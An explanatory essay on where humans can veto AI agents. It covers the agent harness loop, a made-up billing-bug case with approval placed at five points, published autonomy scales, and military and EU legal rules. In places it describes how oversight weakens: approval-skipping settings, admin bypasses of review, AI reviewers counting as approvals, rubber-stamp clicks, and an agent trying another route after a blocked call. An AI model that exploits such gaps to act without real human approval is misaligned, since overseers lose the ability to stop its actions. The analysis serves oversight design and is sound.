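# Human veto points and the meaning of autonomy in AI agent deployments

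## Where a human can say no to an agent

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits, an agent works through a task in many steps and picks the steps itself. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, likewise defines an agent as a system in which the model decides how to reach the goal instead of following a fixed script. Anyone who deploys an agent also has to choose a veto point, the place in the workflow where a person can stop the agent or reject its finished work. It may come before every command, or only after the result has affected customers. Definitions of autonomy disagree about whether an agent is equally autonomous in both cases.

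### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a request in an agreed format. The software around the model, called the harness, can carry out, pause or block that request. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* states bluntly, "The model never runs anything." In a beginner's example from the programmer Simon Willison, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the model replies with a request to call a weather function for that city. The harness finds the request in the text, runs the function and returns the result to the model.

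*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repeats as it works. The harness puts the user's request and its own instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message with no tool call, and a single user request can set off hundreds of calls before that happens.

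Anthropic's guide for developers includes a small example in which a model is asked to fix some failing tests. The model first requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests two file reads, an edit, and a second test run, which passes. It finishes with a sentence reporting the fix.

Every action passes through the harness, so it is the natural place for a person to intervene. Developers can attach a check that blocks a tool call before it runs. The model then receives a rejection message instead of a result, and according to Anthropic it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Rejecting one command therefore does not end the task, and the person will hear about any new approach only if it also needs permission.

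### A billing bug and the point of effect

In an invented example, a software company finds that its billing program charges some customers sales tax twice. An engineer asks an agent to find the fault, fix it and tell the affected customers. The agent edits files and runs tests in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with its own copy of the code. It then opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes kept separate from the main code until someone accepts, or merges, it. After the merge, the company deploys the new code to the servers that produce the bills, and the agent emails the customers.

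The point of effect is the moment when an action changes something outside the agent's own workspace. Merging the changed code reaches this point because colleagues then build on it, while editing a file in the sandbox does not. Deploying the code changes what customers pay, and sending the email puts it in inboxes the company does not control. So one short task has at least three points of effect, and the later ones are harder to undo.

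Anthropic makes a similar distinction in Claude Code, its coding agent. The harness saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, so the user can rewind the edit. The user can't rewind changes to a database, a deployment or any other remote system this way, because the copies cover only files.

An agent's actions can have effects outside its workspace that a user might not expect. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the harness's own tool for running commands, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A pull request can also have effects before anyone merges it. On GitHub, where many companies keep their code, a new pull request can trigger workflows, which are automated jobs that run tests and sometimes have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that when the company's own coding agent pushes changes,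 by default these jobs do not start until a person inspects the changes and clicks a button. In March 2026 GitHub added a setting that lets the jobs run without this approval. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) presents the setting as a trade of some security for faster feedback.

For this reason, "before" and "after" are best measured from when an action takes effect, not from when a command runs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, lists "post-execution review" among the common forms of human oversight, in which a person inspects the results of the agent's actions before the agent commits them or continues. In the billing example, such a review comes after dozens of commands but before anything has left the sandbox.

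### The same task with the veto in five places

Suppose now that the company runs the job five times over, with the same model, tools and request, and moves only the engineer's veto.

An engineer can say no before each command if the agent proposes actions one at a time, such as running a test or changing certain lines. Commands approved earlier have already run, so the engineer can stop only the one on the screen. Claude Code's Manual mode works this way. Anthropic says it stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. If the engineer leaves, the session waits. In scripted runs with nobody at the keyboard, the harness denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or program the developer set up in advance approves it. In recent versions, however, interactive sessions start in auto mode by default, where a second model usually takes the person's place,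 reviewing actions and blocking the risky ones.

**Before the merge.** The agent works alone in a sandbox, where it reads the code, tries fixes, runs the tests and writes up a pull request. The engineer then sees the finished change compared line by line with the old version, but not the attempts the agent abandoned. The main code is still unchanged. If nobody answers the pull request, it stays open and customers keep paying tax twice. Human programmers' work is ordinarily reviewed at this stage too, but GitHub has an extra rule for its own agent. Where a project requires approvals, approval from the person who requested the work doesn't count toward the required number.

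In this deployment, the engineer can say no before the email to customers goes out. By then the fix is already live, and new bills come from the corrected program. The engineer sees a draft message and a list of recipients. Refusing to send the message protects customers from a wrong or clumsy email but doesn't undo a wrong fix. If the engineer never opens the draft, no customer hears from the company.

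A company could put the same kind of gate one step earlier, at deployment. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes a job that halts until a reviewer approves or rejects it. If the reviewer rejects it, the whole workflow fails. The job cannot read the live system's secrets while it waits. According to an older edition of the document, a job that nobody approves within 30 days fails automatically.

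A human can say no during an **objection window**. The agent finishes the email, and the harness schedules it for, say, an hour later. The engineer gets a notice showing the message and the deadline. As before, the fix is live and the email has not been sent, but now it will go out unless somebody objects.

Products already contain windows like this. Gmail holds a message for five seconds after the user presses "Send", and the user can extend that to 30, according to Levine (2023) in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns that the message cannot be recalled after that. Gmail's "undo" button therefore cancels an action that has not happened yet. Google's coding agent Jules applies a window to plans. It shows the user a plan before it writes any code, but Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* says that if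 the user navigates away, a timer will eventually approve the plan, so there is "no need to babysit".

**After the effect.** The agent merges, deploys and sends without stopping, and the engineer then receives a report. The engineer can still refuse to let the work stand, but the effect of refusing depends on the step. Restoring the old billing code is a reversal, since it brings back the earlier state. The email can't be unsent, so a second email apologising for it is a compensating action, a new act that makes up for one that can't be undone. Refunding a customer whom the faulty fix overcharged is also a compensating action. If the engineer never reads the report, the fix and the emails stand.

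### What silence does

The first three deployments all require prior approval, so a step does not take effect until a person says yes. If the person doesn't respond, the work stops. In an objection window, the action proceeds if no one responds. When people can object only after the action has taken effect, it stands if no one responds. The difference matters because people often fail to respond for reasons unrelated to the merits of the action. They may be asleep or in a meeting, or the notice may have gone to a colleague who has left.

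One settings menu can offer both rules. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes "required reviewers", which holds a job until one of up to six named people or teams approves it, and a "wait timer", which delays the job by one minute to 30 days. The timer alone doesn't require anyone's approval. It creates an objection window only if somebody knows it is running and can cancel the job.

When a user doesn't respond, what gets refused also depends on how the harness words the question. In a forum thread, *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported asking the agent to start by planning, then switching to another window. Cursor asked for permission to enter plan mode, the request expired after 15 seconds, and the software told the agent that the user had rejected it. Silence counted as a no, as it does under prior approval, but here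 it ruled out the cautious option, so the agent skipped the planning the user wanted.

### Advice, off-switches and logs

Whether a human reviewer can veto an agent's work or only advise on it depends on the settings. On GitHub, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* describes a request for changes as "purely informational" unless the project has a rule that makes reviews binding. Without that rule, a colleague can merge the agent's pull request over the reviewer's objection. Even with it, owners and administrators can merge a pull request that nobody has approved. Deployment gates have a similar bypass unless the company turns it off. The review screen may not make it obvious which settings apply.

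The same goes for automated reviewers. Since September 2026 GitHub's AI reviewer has given an assessment of whether a pull request is ready to approve. By default this assessment does not count toward the approvals required for a merge, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Administrators can make it count, for a whole organisation or for chosen parts of the code. In a project that requires one approval, the billing fix could then satisfy the rule without any human approval.

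An off-switch is cruder than a veto because it stops the agent entirely instead of rejecting a particular action. In Claude Code, when the user presses Escape, the harness cancels the running tool call and waits. If the user types a correction without pressing Escape, the model reads it only after the calls in progress have finished. An off-switch used halfway through the customer emails would stop the remaining ones but could not recall those already sent. It also requires somebody to be watching at the right moment, whereas an approval gate holds the action until somebody responds.

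An audit log records what an agent did but does not stop it. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine, so an engineer can read on Monday what the agent did on Friday. A veto after the effect depends on some such record, because people cannot refuse work they do not know about. But if a company gives no one the power to restore the old billing code, its staff have no veto over the change, even with perfect logs.

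### Are the five deployments equally autonomous?

The agent's capability, meaning what it can do successfully regardless of its permissions, is the same in all five. Only the harness and the rules around it differ, and an administrator can change those in an afternoon. Zhou and colleagues therefore call the level of autonomy "a configurable parameter of the harness". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, one of several published scales, also treats autonomy as a design decision, defining it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement.

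That leaves open what counts as involvement. An engineer who must approve forty commands is plainly involved. An engineer who could have stopped the email during its hour in the queue, but did not look, is harder to classify, and so is one who can restore the old code next week. All five deployments let the engineer say no, but only three require the engineer's approval. By the time the engineer says no, the damage already done ranges from none to a mailbox full of wrong messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used millions of interactions to study how much autonomy people grant their agents, and any answer depends on which of these differences "autonomy" is meant to cover.

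## How autonomy scales treat approval and reversal

Published scales of autonomy mostly rank systems by how much of a decision a person has handed over. Nearly all include a role for someone who must approve an action before it happens, but few include one for someone who can reverse it afterwards, and those few differ on where that role belongs on the scale.

### Ten levels for a single decision

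Later writers usually start from the scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms with varying degrees of computer help. Most readers now know the scale from a shorter version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints that version, which is paraphrased below.

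| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
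| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it chooses to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human |

Levels 5, 6 and 7 correspond to prior approval, the objection window and the report after the effect. At level 6, the human's protection depends on the length of the window, which the scale does not specify. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the 1978 wording, in which the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The 2000 version allows only "a restricted time to veto". Gmail's five-second delay fits the 2000 wording but probably not the 1978 one.

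From level 7 up, the human has no veto. Levels 7 to 10 differ only in when the human is informed: always, on request, at the computer's discretion, or never. An engineer gets a report on the billing fix at level 7 but has to ask for one at level 8. The level doesn't depend on whether the engineer can restore the old code, so a company with one-click rollback and a company with no rollback can both be at level 7.

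Johnson and colleagues list the functions in the original three-page table as requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. They point out that the table has no function for stopping an action, even though level 6 makes no sense without one. The table also has no function for undoing an action.

Later users also applied the original table more broadly than it was intended. Its title limits it to "a single elemental decisive step", but an agent's job contains dozens. If the engineer approves only the email to customers, the email is at level 5, the merge and the deployment are at level 7, and the job as a whole has no single level. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens partly addressed this by allowing a separate level for each of four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out). Sheridan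 remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected".

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, 2025) grades the whole working relationship between user and agent rather than a single decision, and defines each of its five levels by the user's role. It illustrates all five with the same agent and the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out.

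- At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report, and carries out nothing it has suggested until the user approves.
- At L2 the user is a collaborator. Both sides plan and work, and the user can edit what the agent has written or take over its part.
- At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for advice. The user may have no way to edit the work directly, but can pause the agent, request changes to earlier steps and have it run them again.
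- At L4 the user is an approver. The agent makes its own plan and comes back only when something blocks it, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a signature. The user can list beforehand which actions need approval.
- At L5 the user is an observer, with activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

Collaborators and consultants, near the bottom of the scale, can rewrite work the agent has done or send it back, but they do so while the job is still under way. Approval is the characteristic power of L4. None of the five roles describes someone who leaves the agent alone until it finishes, then reviews the result and restores the earlier version.

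An observer has much less control than an approver, because an observer "cannot provide input nor change the trajectory of agent activity". If the agent in the billing job began emailing the wrong customers, an observer could only halt the whole run. An approver who had listed "sending email" as an action requiring approval could refuse the message and let the rest of the job continue.

L5 is the best fit, though an imperfect one, for an agent whose user can revert finished work. Feng and colleagues grade agents by user involvement, and this agent operated without any. L4 is wrong because the agent doesn't wait for approval. L3 matches the user's power, but an L3 agent consults its user, and this one consulted nobody. L5 is imperfect because it gives the user only logs and an off-switch, while this user can also restore the old billing code. The scale has no way to record that power, so two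 companies can both run L5 agents even if only one of them can reverse a bad fix.

The choice of example may explain part of the omission. The agent produces a report, which the user can throw away if they dislike it. Whether the user can undo the agent's work matters more when the product is a deployment or a mass email.

Later adaptations of the scale have changed its top level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles to grade companies' internal agents, but its L5 user can only monitor. In Safin and Balta's 2026 adaptation, the L5 human "monitors and can intervene". Depending on the document, an observer has no control, an off-switch or a general right to step in. An engineer who has an hour to cancel an email is an observer only under the last description.

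The "user" in this scheme is whoever made the request, which may be another AI agent. If a coordinating agent orders the billing fix and approves the merge, the billing agent is at L4 even though no person approved anything.

### Reversibility enters the levels

Several scales from 2026 do account for whether an action can be undone. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) present a scale they wrote for ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. It grades the autonomy an organisation allows an agent, from A1 to A5. At A1 a person calls the agent for one bounded task. At A2 the agent only advises. At A3 it carries out multi-step tasks under supervision. At A4 it pursues a goal without anyone approving individual actions, some of which may be irreversible. At A5 the organisation sets policies and delegates the authority to act within them.

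An action qualifies for A3 if a human approves it, if it is reversible to a previous step, or if some mitigation is in place. Because reversibility can substitute for approval, an agent whose merges an engineer must approve is at the same level as one whose merges the engineer can only undo afterwards.

This is a sensible way to ration people's attention, since approving every harmless edit wastes the engineer's day. But approval and reversal protect against different mistakes. Only approval can stop a bad email from being sent, and reversal works only if someone notices the error. Zheng and colleagues are also inconsistent about the rule. They later describe A3 agents as "supervised, interruptible, and reversible", which turns alternatives into joint requirements.

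The deployment described in the paper is closer to the strict version. Its agents find and repair gaps in data from drilling sensors, while a supervisor monitors the results, approves consequential repairs and can reverse them. The company judged the system technically capable of A4 but kept it at A3, because an unchecked repair can corrupt other data, sometimes silently. The paper also gives reversibility as a reason A3 is safe enough. These two points are in tension, because a silent error can stay in place for months even if it is reversible in principle.

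Zheng and colleagues use a coding agent as their example of reversible work. When it commits changes (saves them to the project's history), people can go back to the previous version, whereas nobody can take back a command to an industrial chemical process. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) shows that a commit is harder to reverse once someone builds on it. In one scenario, an agent made a commit and a colleague added another on top. In both test cases, the standard undo, which steps back by one commit, removed the colleague's commit from the end of the branch and left the agent's in place. When the researchers added a check that the agent's commit was still the latest, the software stopped without undoing anything, which preserved the colleague's work.

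Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for calling an action restorable. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent's side must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Putting back the billing program's old code meets the third condition only if no customer has yet received a wrong bill. After that, the company owes refunds, which compensate customers but don't restore the earlier state.

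Their classes run from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), each with a suggested policy. The agent may take restorable actions and then notify someone. If an action can be compensated for at a known cost, the agent should ask first or stay within a budget agreed in advance. Irreversible actions need explicit authorisation. The policies for restorable and irreversible actions are close to levels 7 and 5 of the old ten-level scale, respectively, and reversibility decides which applies. Reversibility here is a reason for granting autonomy, not part of its definition. The classes are less clear-cut than they look, however. In an AI-assisted review of the draft ratings for 148 tools, one of the two authors gave the same rating as the draft for only 75. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might observe a change and who could carry out the recovery.

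*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) goes furthest in separating approval from reversal. It keeps Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels, with a looser version of the observer level, and adds five levels of "agency", meaning what the system can perceive and affect. Agency L3 is read-only access to outside sources. L4 covers writes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, and L5 covers writes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. On this account, reversibility depends on the action rather than on who authorises it, so a payment is just as hard to recover whether a director approved it or an agent sent it alone.

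This is the clearest treatment of the problem among these scales. In practice, it means a designer can make an action easier to undo without adding or removing any approval. In one such method, which Safin and Balta call write staging, the agent writes to a draft layer, and the official record doesn't change until someone explicitly promotes the draft. Pull requests work much the same way for code.

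Applying the scale still takes a good deal of judgement, as one of Safin and Balta's worked cases shows. A public organisation uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the responsible unit. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers left out the approval step and kept only a rule that sends doubtful items to an expert. Safin and Balta rate the emails as reversible because recipients can correct mistakes. This is a loose use of "reversible", since someone who forwards a misdirected document has still read it. Waghmare and Sufi class intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible even when the sender can delete the stored message. Part of the difference is due to the recipients, since the public organisation's emails go to its own units. The emails in the billing job go to customers, so the stricter rating is right for them.

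The autonomy scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) doesn't include reversal. The paper proposes software that widens or narrows an agent's authority as the evidence about the agent changes. Shajari wrote the levels for a trading agent and doesn't claim that they hold universally. At A0 the agent observes, and at A1 it recommends. At A2 it may take a consequential action only after human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation. At A3 it acts alone within set bounds, and at A4 it can also delegate to other agents.

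This scheme treats approval as both a level and a separate setting. In one example, only orders above $20,000 need human approval, so an agent whose ceiling is A3 must still ask before placing a $25,000 order. Authority has eleven components, including spending limits, permitted markets and expiry dates, but none of them covers whether anyone can undo a trade.

Two more scales from 2026 give reversibility different roles. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a scale for software security work, an L3 agent may act alone only if its actions are reversible and limited in their consequences, and a person can veto or halt them in real time. This scale requires both reversibility and a veto, whereas Zheng and colleagues accept reversibility in place of a veto. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) ties reversibility to Level 4, the highest level it lists, where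 the system carries out high-criticality acts. It draws on the example of self-driving cars, which must be able to reach a safe condition when something goes wrong. For software, the equivalent is rolling back to a stable state. At ExxonMobil, by contrast, irreversible actions become permissible at the fourth level.

### The billing job on five scales

The table below applies five of these scales to the five versions of the billing job. Each entry is the grade for the step at which the engineer can say no. Shajari's levels are for trading, so that column applies them by analogy. The column for Safin and Balta gives only autonomy.

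| Veto point | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Safin and Balta | Shajari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before each command | 5 | L1 or L4 | A3 | L4 | A2 |
| Before the merge | 5 | L4 | A3 | L4 | A2 |
| Before the email | 5 | L4 | A3 | L4 | A2 |
| Objection window | 6 | Between L4 and L5 | A3 | L5 | A3 |
| After the effect | 7 | L5 | A3 for the code, A3 or A4 for the email | L5 | A3 |

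One entry in the top row is disputed. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, an engineer who approves forty commands resembles an operator, because at L1 the agent carries out no suggestion without approval. But an operator also plans, and here the agent has done all the planning. Judged by who plans, the engineer is an approver with unusually many commands to approve. The other four columns depend only on approval, so this dispute doesn't affect them.

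Below that, three rows get nearly identical grades even though they feel quite different to the engineer. Whether the engineer approves forty commands, one pull request or one email, the grade is level 5, A3 or A2. The scales record that a step needs approval but not how much has happened by then, which in the third row includes a live change to customers' bills.

The scales differ most on the objection window. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has a level for it. Shajari's scale groups it with reporting after the effect, because the agent can act without approval and an hour of silence isn't a confirmation. Zheng and colleagues' wording groups it with prior approval, because the engineer can interrupt the action and the delay arguably counts as a mitigation. It fits neither the approver nor the observer role in Feng and colleagues' scale, because the engineer can block a single email but isn't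 required to act. Safin and Balta's looser L5 covers it. Under *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the email would fail the L3 test even though the engineer can veto it before it is sent, because nobody can unsend it.

In the last row, the code meets Zheng and colleagues' condition for A3 because the old program can be restored. The email meets it only if a later apology counts as mitigation, a term they don't define. If it does, all five versions of the job are at A3; otherwise, the unattended run is at A3 for the code and A4 for the email.

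Two scales use the label "A3" differently. Zheng and colleagues' A3 includes agents that must ask before every action, while Shajari's A3 is the first level at which agents no longer have to ask. A buyer who orders "an A3 agent" could get either kind.

These grades all come from the settings, so they would be the same if the engineer clicked "approve" forty times without reading a line. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) is stricter about its T2 tier, in which a human approves every material action. A deployment earns that tier only if its approval log shows that the approvals are substantive. The evidence might include how long people take to approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, and whether they catch wrong ones a tester has planted.

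### If autonomy means ability

Some definitions of autonomy would, by design, give all five versions the same grade. Johnson and colleagues distinguish two everyday senses of the word. Self-sufficiency is how far something can operate without outside help, such as a Roomba vacuuming a room by itself. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, which the Mars rover lacked because NASA's engineers controlled it tightly. Johnson and colleagues observe that a machine at level 6 is semi-autonomous according to the scale, but fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, since it can do the whole task. It has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness, because it works entirely at the human's direction.

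Definitions based on capability use the first sense. Lassiter and Bent (2026) survey ways of measuring how agent-like a system is in *Defining AI Agents*. They describe autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, and list it alongside abilities such as using tools, pursuing goals and staying coherent over time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents partly by the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and Morris and colleagues tie autonomy to levels of general capability in "Levels of AGI". An approval step changes what an agent may do without changing any of these capabilities.

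Zheng and colleagues also have a scale of this kind, separate from their permission scale. It runs from C1, a model or tool that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that can run an entire operation. C4 is for agents that can plan and complete open-ended work from a goal, and their example is advanced coding agents. The billing agent is C4 wherever the engineer's veto is placed, because it finds a fault, fixes it and writes to customers from one request.

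The best argument for this view is that permission is easy to change. Somebody may switch the approvals off, so a company assessing its risks should want to know what the agent could do without them. Feng and colleagues, who otherwise treat autonomy as a design choice, give an example. Suppose an L5 agent can earn money entirely by itself, and an L4 agent needs only a user's simple approval to do the same. The two carry similar risks, even though only the L5 agent would pass a test that forbade any human help. Feng and colleagues also propose to assign levels by finding out how much help an agent needs to succeed, which makes the levels depend on capability even though their definition of autonomy was meant to exclude it.

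A company can't use a capability grade to predict which of an agent's mistakes will reach customers. If two C4 agents write the same bad email and only one needs approval before sending, only the other will send it. Capability grades also work poorly for simple systems that nobody watches. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that has only a calculator and runs all day in the background of a user's application. Calling that agent low in autonomy because it can do very little would hide the fact that it runs without supervision, which a supervisor needs to know.

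The ExxonMobil framework uses both grades. Capability sets a ceiling (a C4 agent can have at most A4), and the company then lowers the permitted level until it finds the risk acceptable. Reversibility is part of that risk assessment. Another company system, graded C3, helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas wells. It could run at A3 but only gives advice, at A2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

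### Control without less automation

Shneiderman objects to using a single scale. On the ten-level scale, more automation always means less human control, so designers come to believe that they must trade one for the other. He finds the same assumption in the levels for self-driving cars. He instead plots automation and human control on separate axes, and usually aims for a high level of both. A modern camera, for example, does a great deal automatically but leaves the photographer in charge of the picture. An airbag is highly automated with almost no human control, because a crash leaves no time for any. Playing the piano involves a lot of human control and little automation, and a mousetrap involves little of either.

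This explains why undoing fits so badly into the ten levels. The agent does essentially the same work in all five versions of the billing job, so they score about the same on the automation axis and differ on the control axis. Giving the engineer a reliable way to restore the old code increases control in the last version without reducing automation. The ten levels can't represent this change, because on a single scale control increases only when automation decreases. Shneiderman mentions a similar case. Automated trading has caused crashes that cost billions of dollars within minutes, but market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs of the trades.

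Unlike the ladders, his chart has no units, so readers can't use it to determine whether approving forty commands gives an engineer more control than reading one pull request carefully, or how much control a rollback button gives if nobody has tried it. The ten-level scale at least assigns a number to a given step, though the number doesn't reflect whether anyone can reverse the step.

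## Legal and official rules that turn on when a human can intervene

A research scale can leave the objection window between two levels of autonomy, but officials have to classify it. Their classification determines whether a weapon needs approval from senior Pentagon officials or whether a lender may reject an applicant automatically. The rules below, from the US military, the European Union and Utah, draw the line in different places.

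### Weapons and who picked the target

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. The Department of Defense last updated it in January 2023, according to a March 2026 primer for members of Congress (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines three kinds of weapon.

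An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous system is an autonomous system whose operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

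| Kind of weapon | Does the definition require an operator to select the target? | Does it require that an operator can halt the engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | No | Yes |
| Other autonomous | No | No |

A weapon is therefore still autonomous even if an operator watches every engagement and is ready to abort it. A "fire and forget" missile can be semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back, provided the crew chose the target and launched the missile in a way that makes its seeker likely to find only that target. By the same rule, requiring prior approval for the billing job would change its label from autonomous to semi-autonomous, but giving someone a window to object would not.

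The operator must also choose a specific target or target group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A model of tank does not qualify, because someone who launches a weapon at "any tank of this type" has approved a category and left the weapon to select the target. Similarly, in the billing job, approving an email to whomever the agent finds was overcharged is approving a category, unlike approving an email to forty named customers. Once the operator has chosen the target, the weapon may do a great deal by itself, including tracking the target and timing the shot.

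The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do but a semi-autonomous one by what its users *intend*, so the same hardware could fit both definitions. It partly resolves this overlap by treating a weapon with both modes as autonomous for senior review. It also bars commanders from using an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption without specific approval. This partly addresses the worry that somebody may switch the approvals off, though only through a rule about use, not a physical limit.

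The label matters mainly because of that senior review. An autonomous weapon needs approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and a second round of approvals before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt only for certain defensive jobs, such as protecting a staffed base or ship from rapid or overwhelming attacks, and only if they select equipment, not people, as targets. An operator's power to halt the weapon can therefore substitute for the power to select its targets, but only within these narrow limits. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

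None of this requires a person to approve each shot. The general requirement is that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves a lot to whoever decides what is appropriate. A weapon that can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or get more input from its operator. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so an AI agent that attacks computer networks is outside these definitions no matter who approves its commands.

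The 2023 edition changed the central definition very little. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the glossary still defines an operator as a person. A larger change may be coming. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to speed up AI adoption while keeping systems "robust, steerable, controllable". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the secretary in a letter that month about a rushed rewrite, and asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed operators' judgment. The 90 days ran out in early September, so a newer edition may have replaced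 the 2023 wording.

Commentators disagree about how much needs rewriting. A July 2026 article in Just Security, a national security law journal, argues for tighter definitions instead of an overhaul, since people routinely use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably. CSIS wants to go further and treat the software that combines sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right. Under the 2023 wording, a weapon remains semi-autonomous even if software finds targets, ranks them and presents them to an operator, as long as the operator keeps control over the choice. It is unclear how the definition would apply to an operator who accepts the top suggestion every time. European judges have faced much the same problem in consumer credit.

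### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human involvement. An agent's decision to cut off a customer for non-payment would probably qualify, while an email about a billing fix would be very unlikely to.

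The word "solely" in Article 22 makes the timing of human involvement matter. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that processing is automated when it happens without human intervention. If an employee weighs the case and decides before the applicant gets an answer, Article 22 does not apply to that decision. A token click isn't enough, because under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the person needs the authority and competence to change the result.

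A company may let software alone make a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In its 2023 ruling on credit scores, discussed below, the EU's Court of Justice read the same minimum rights into laws that authorise automated decisions.

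This veto differs from the engineer's because the affected person triggers it, usually after the decision, and a company employee then carries it out. If a rejected applicant doesn't complain, the rejection stands. The right guarantees only a second look by a human, who may confirm the refusal. Even a successful challenge may come too late for someone who needed the loan to buy a particular house.

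The leading case on where the decision happens is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay and sends it to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it gave her the score and a broad account of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

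The Court examined three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly, to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that software produced the score. The judges assessed its effects using the German court's finding that a low score leads the bank to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore already an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

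The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally didn't have that information. The article would then not cover SCHUFA's scoring, even though the scoring largely settled the outcome.

The first step of this reasoning is the most contestable. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, called it "less clear" that a score can be a decision, and pointed out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. That makes the ruling hard to apply in advance, because the same score could be a decision at a bank that almost always follows it but only advice at a bank that often doesn't. The agency may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with. Still, the ruling bears on rubber-stamp approval, which most of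 the autonomy scales overlook. The Court placed the decision at the earlier point where the outcome was in practice settled, without holding that a bank clerk who follows the score doesn't count as a human. By analogy, a ranked list of targets from targeting software would be the decision wherever operators nearly always take the first entry.

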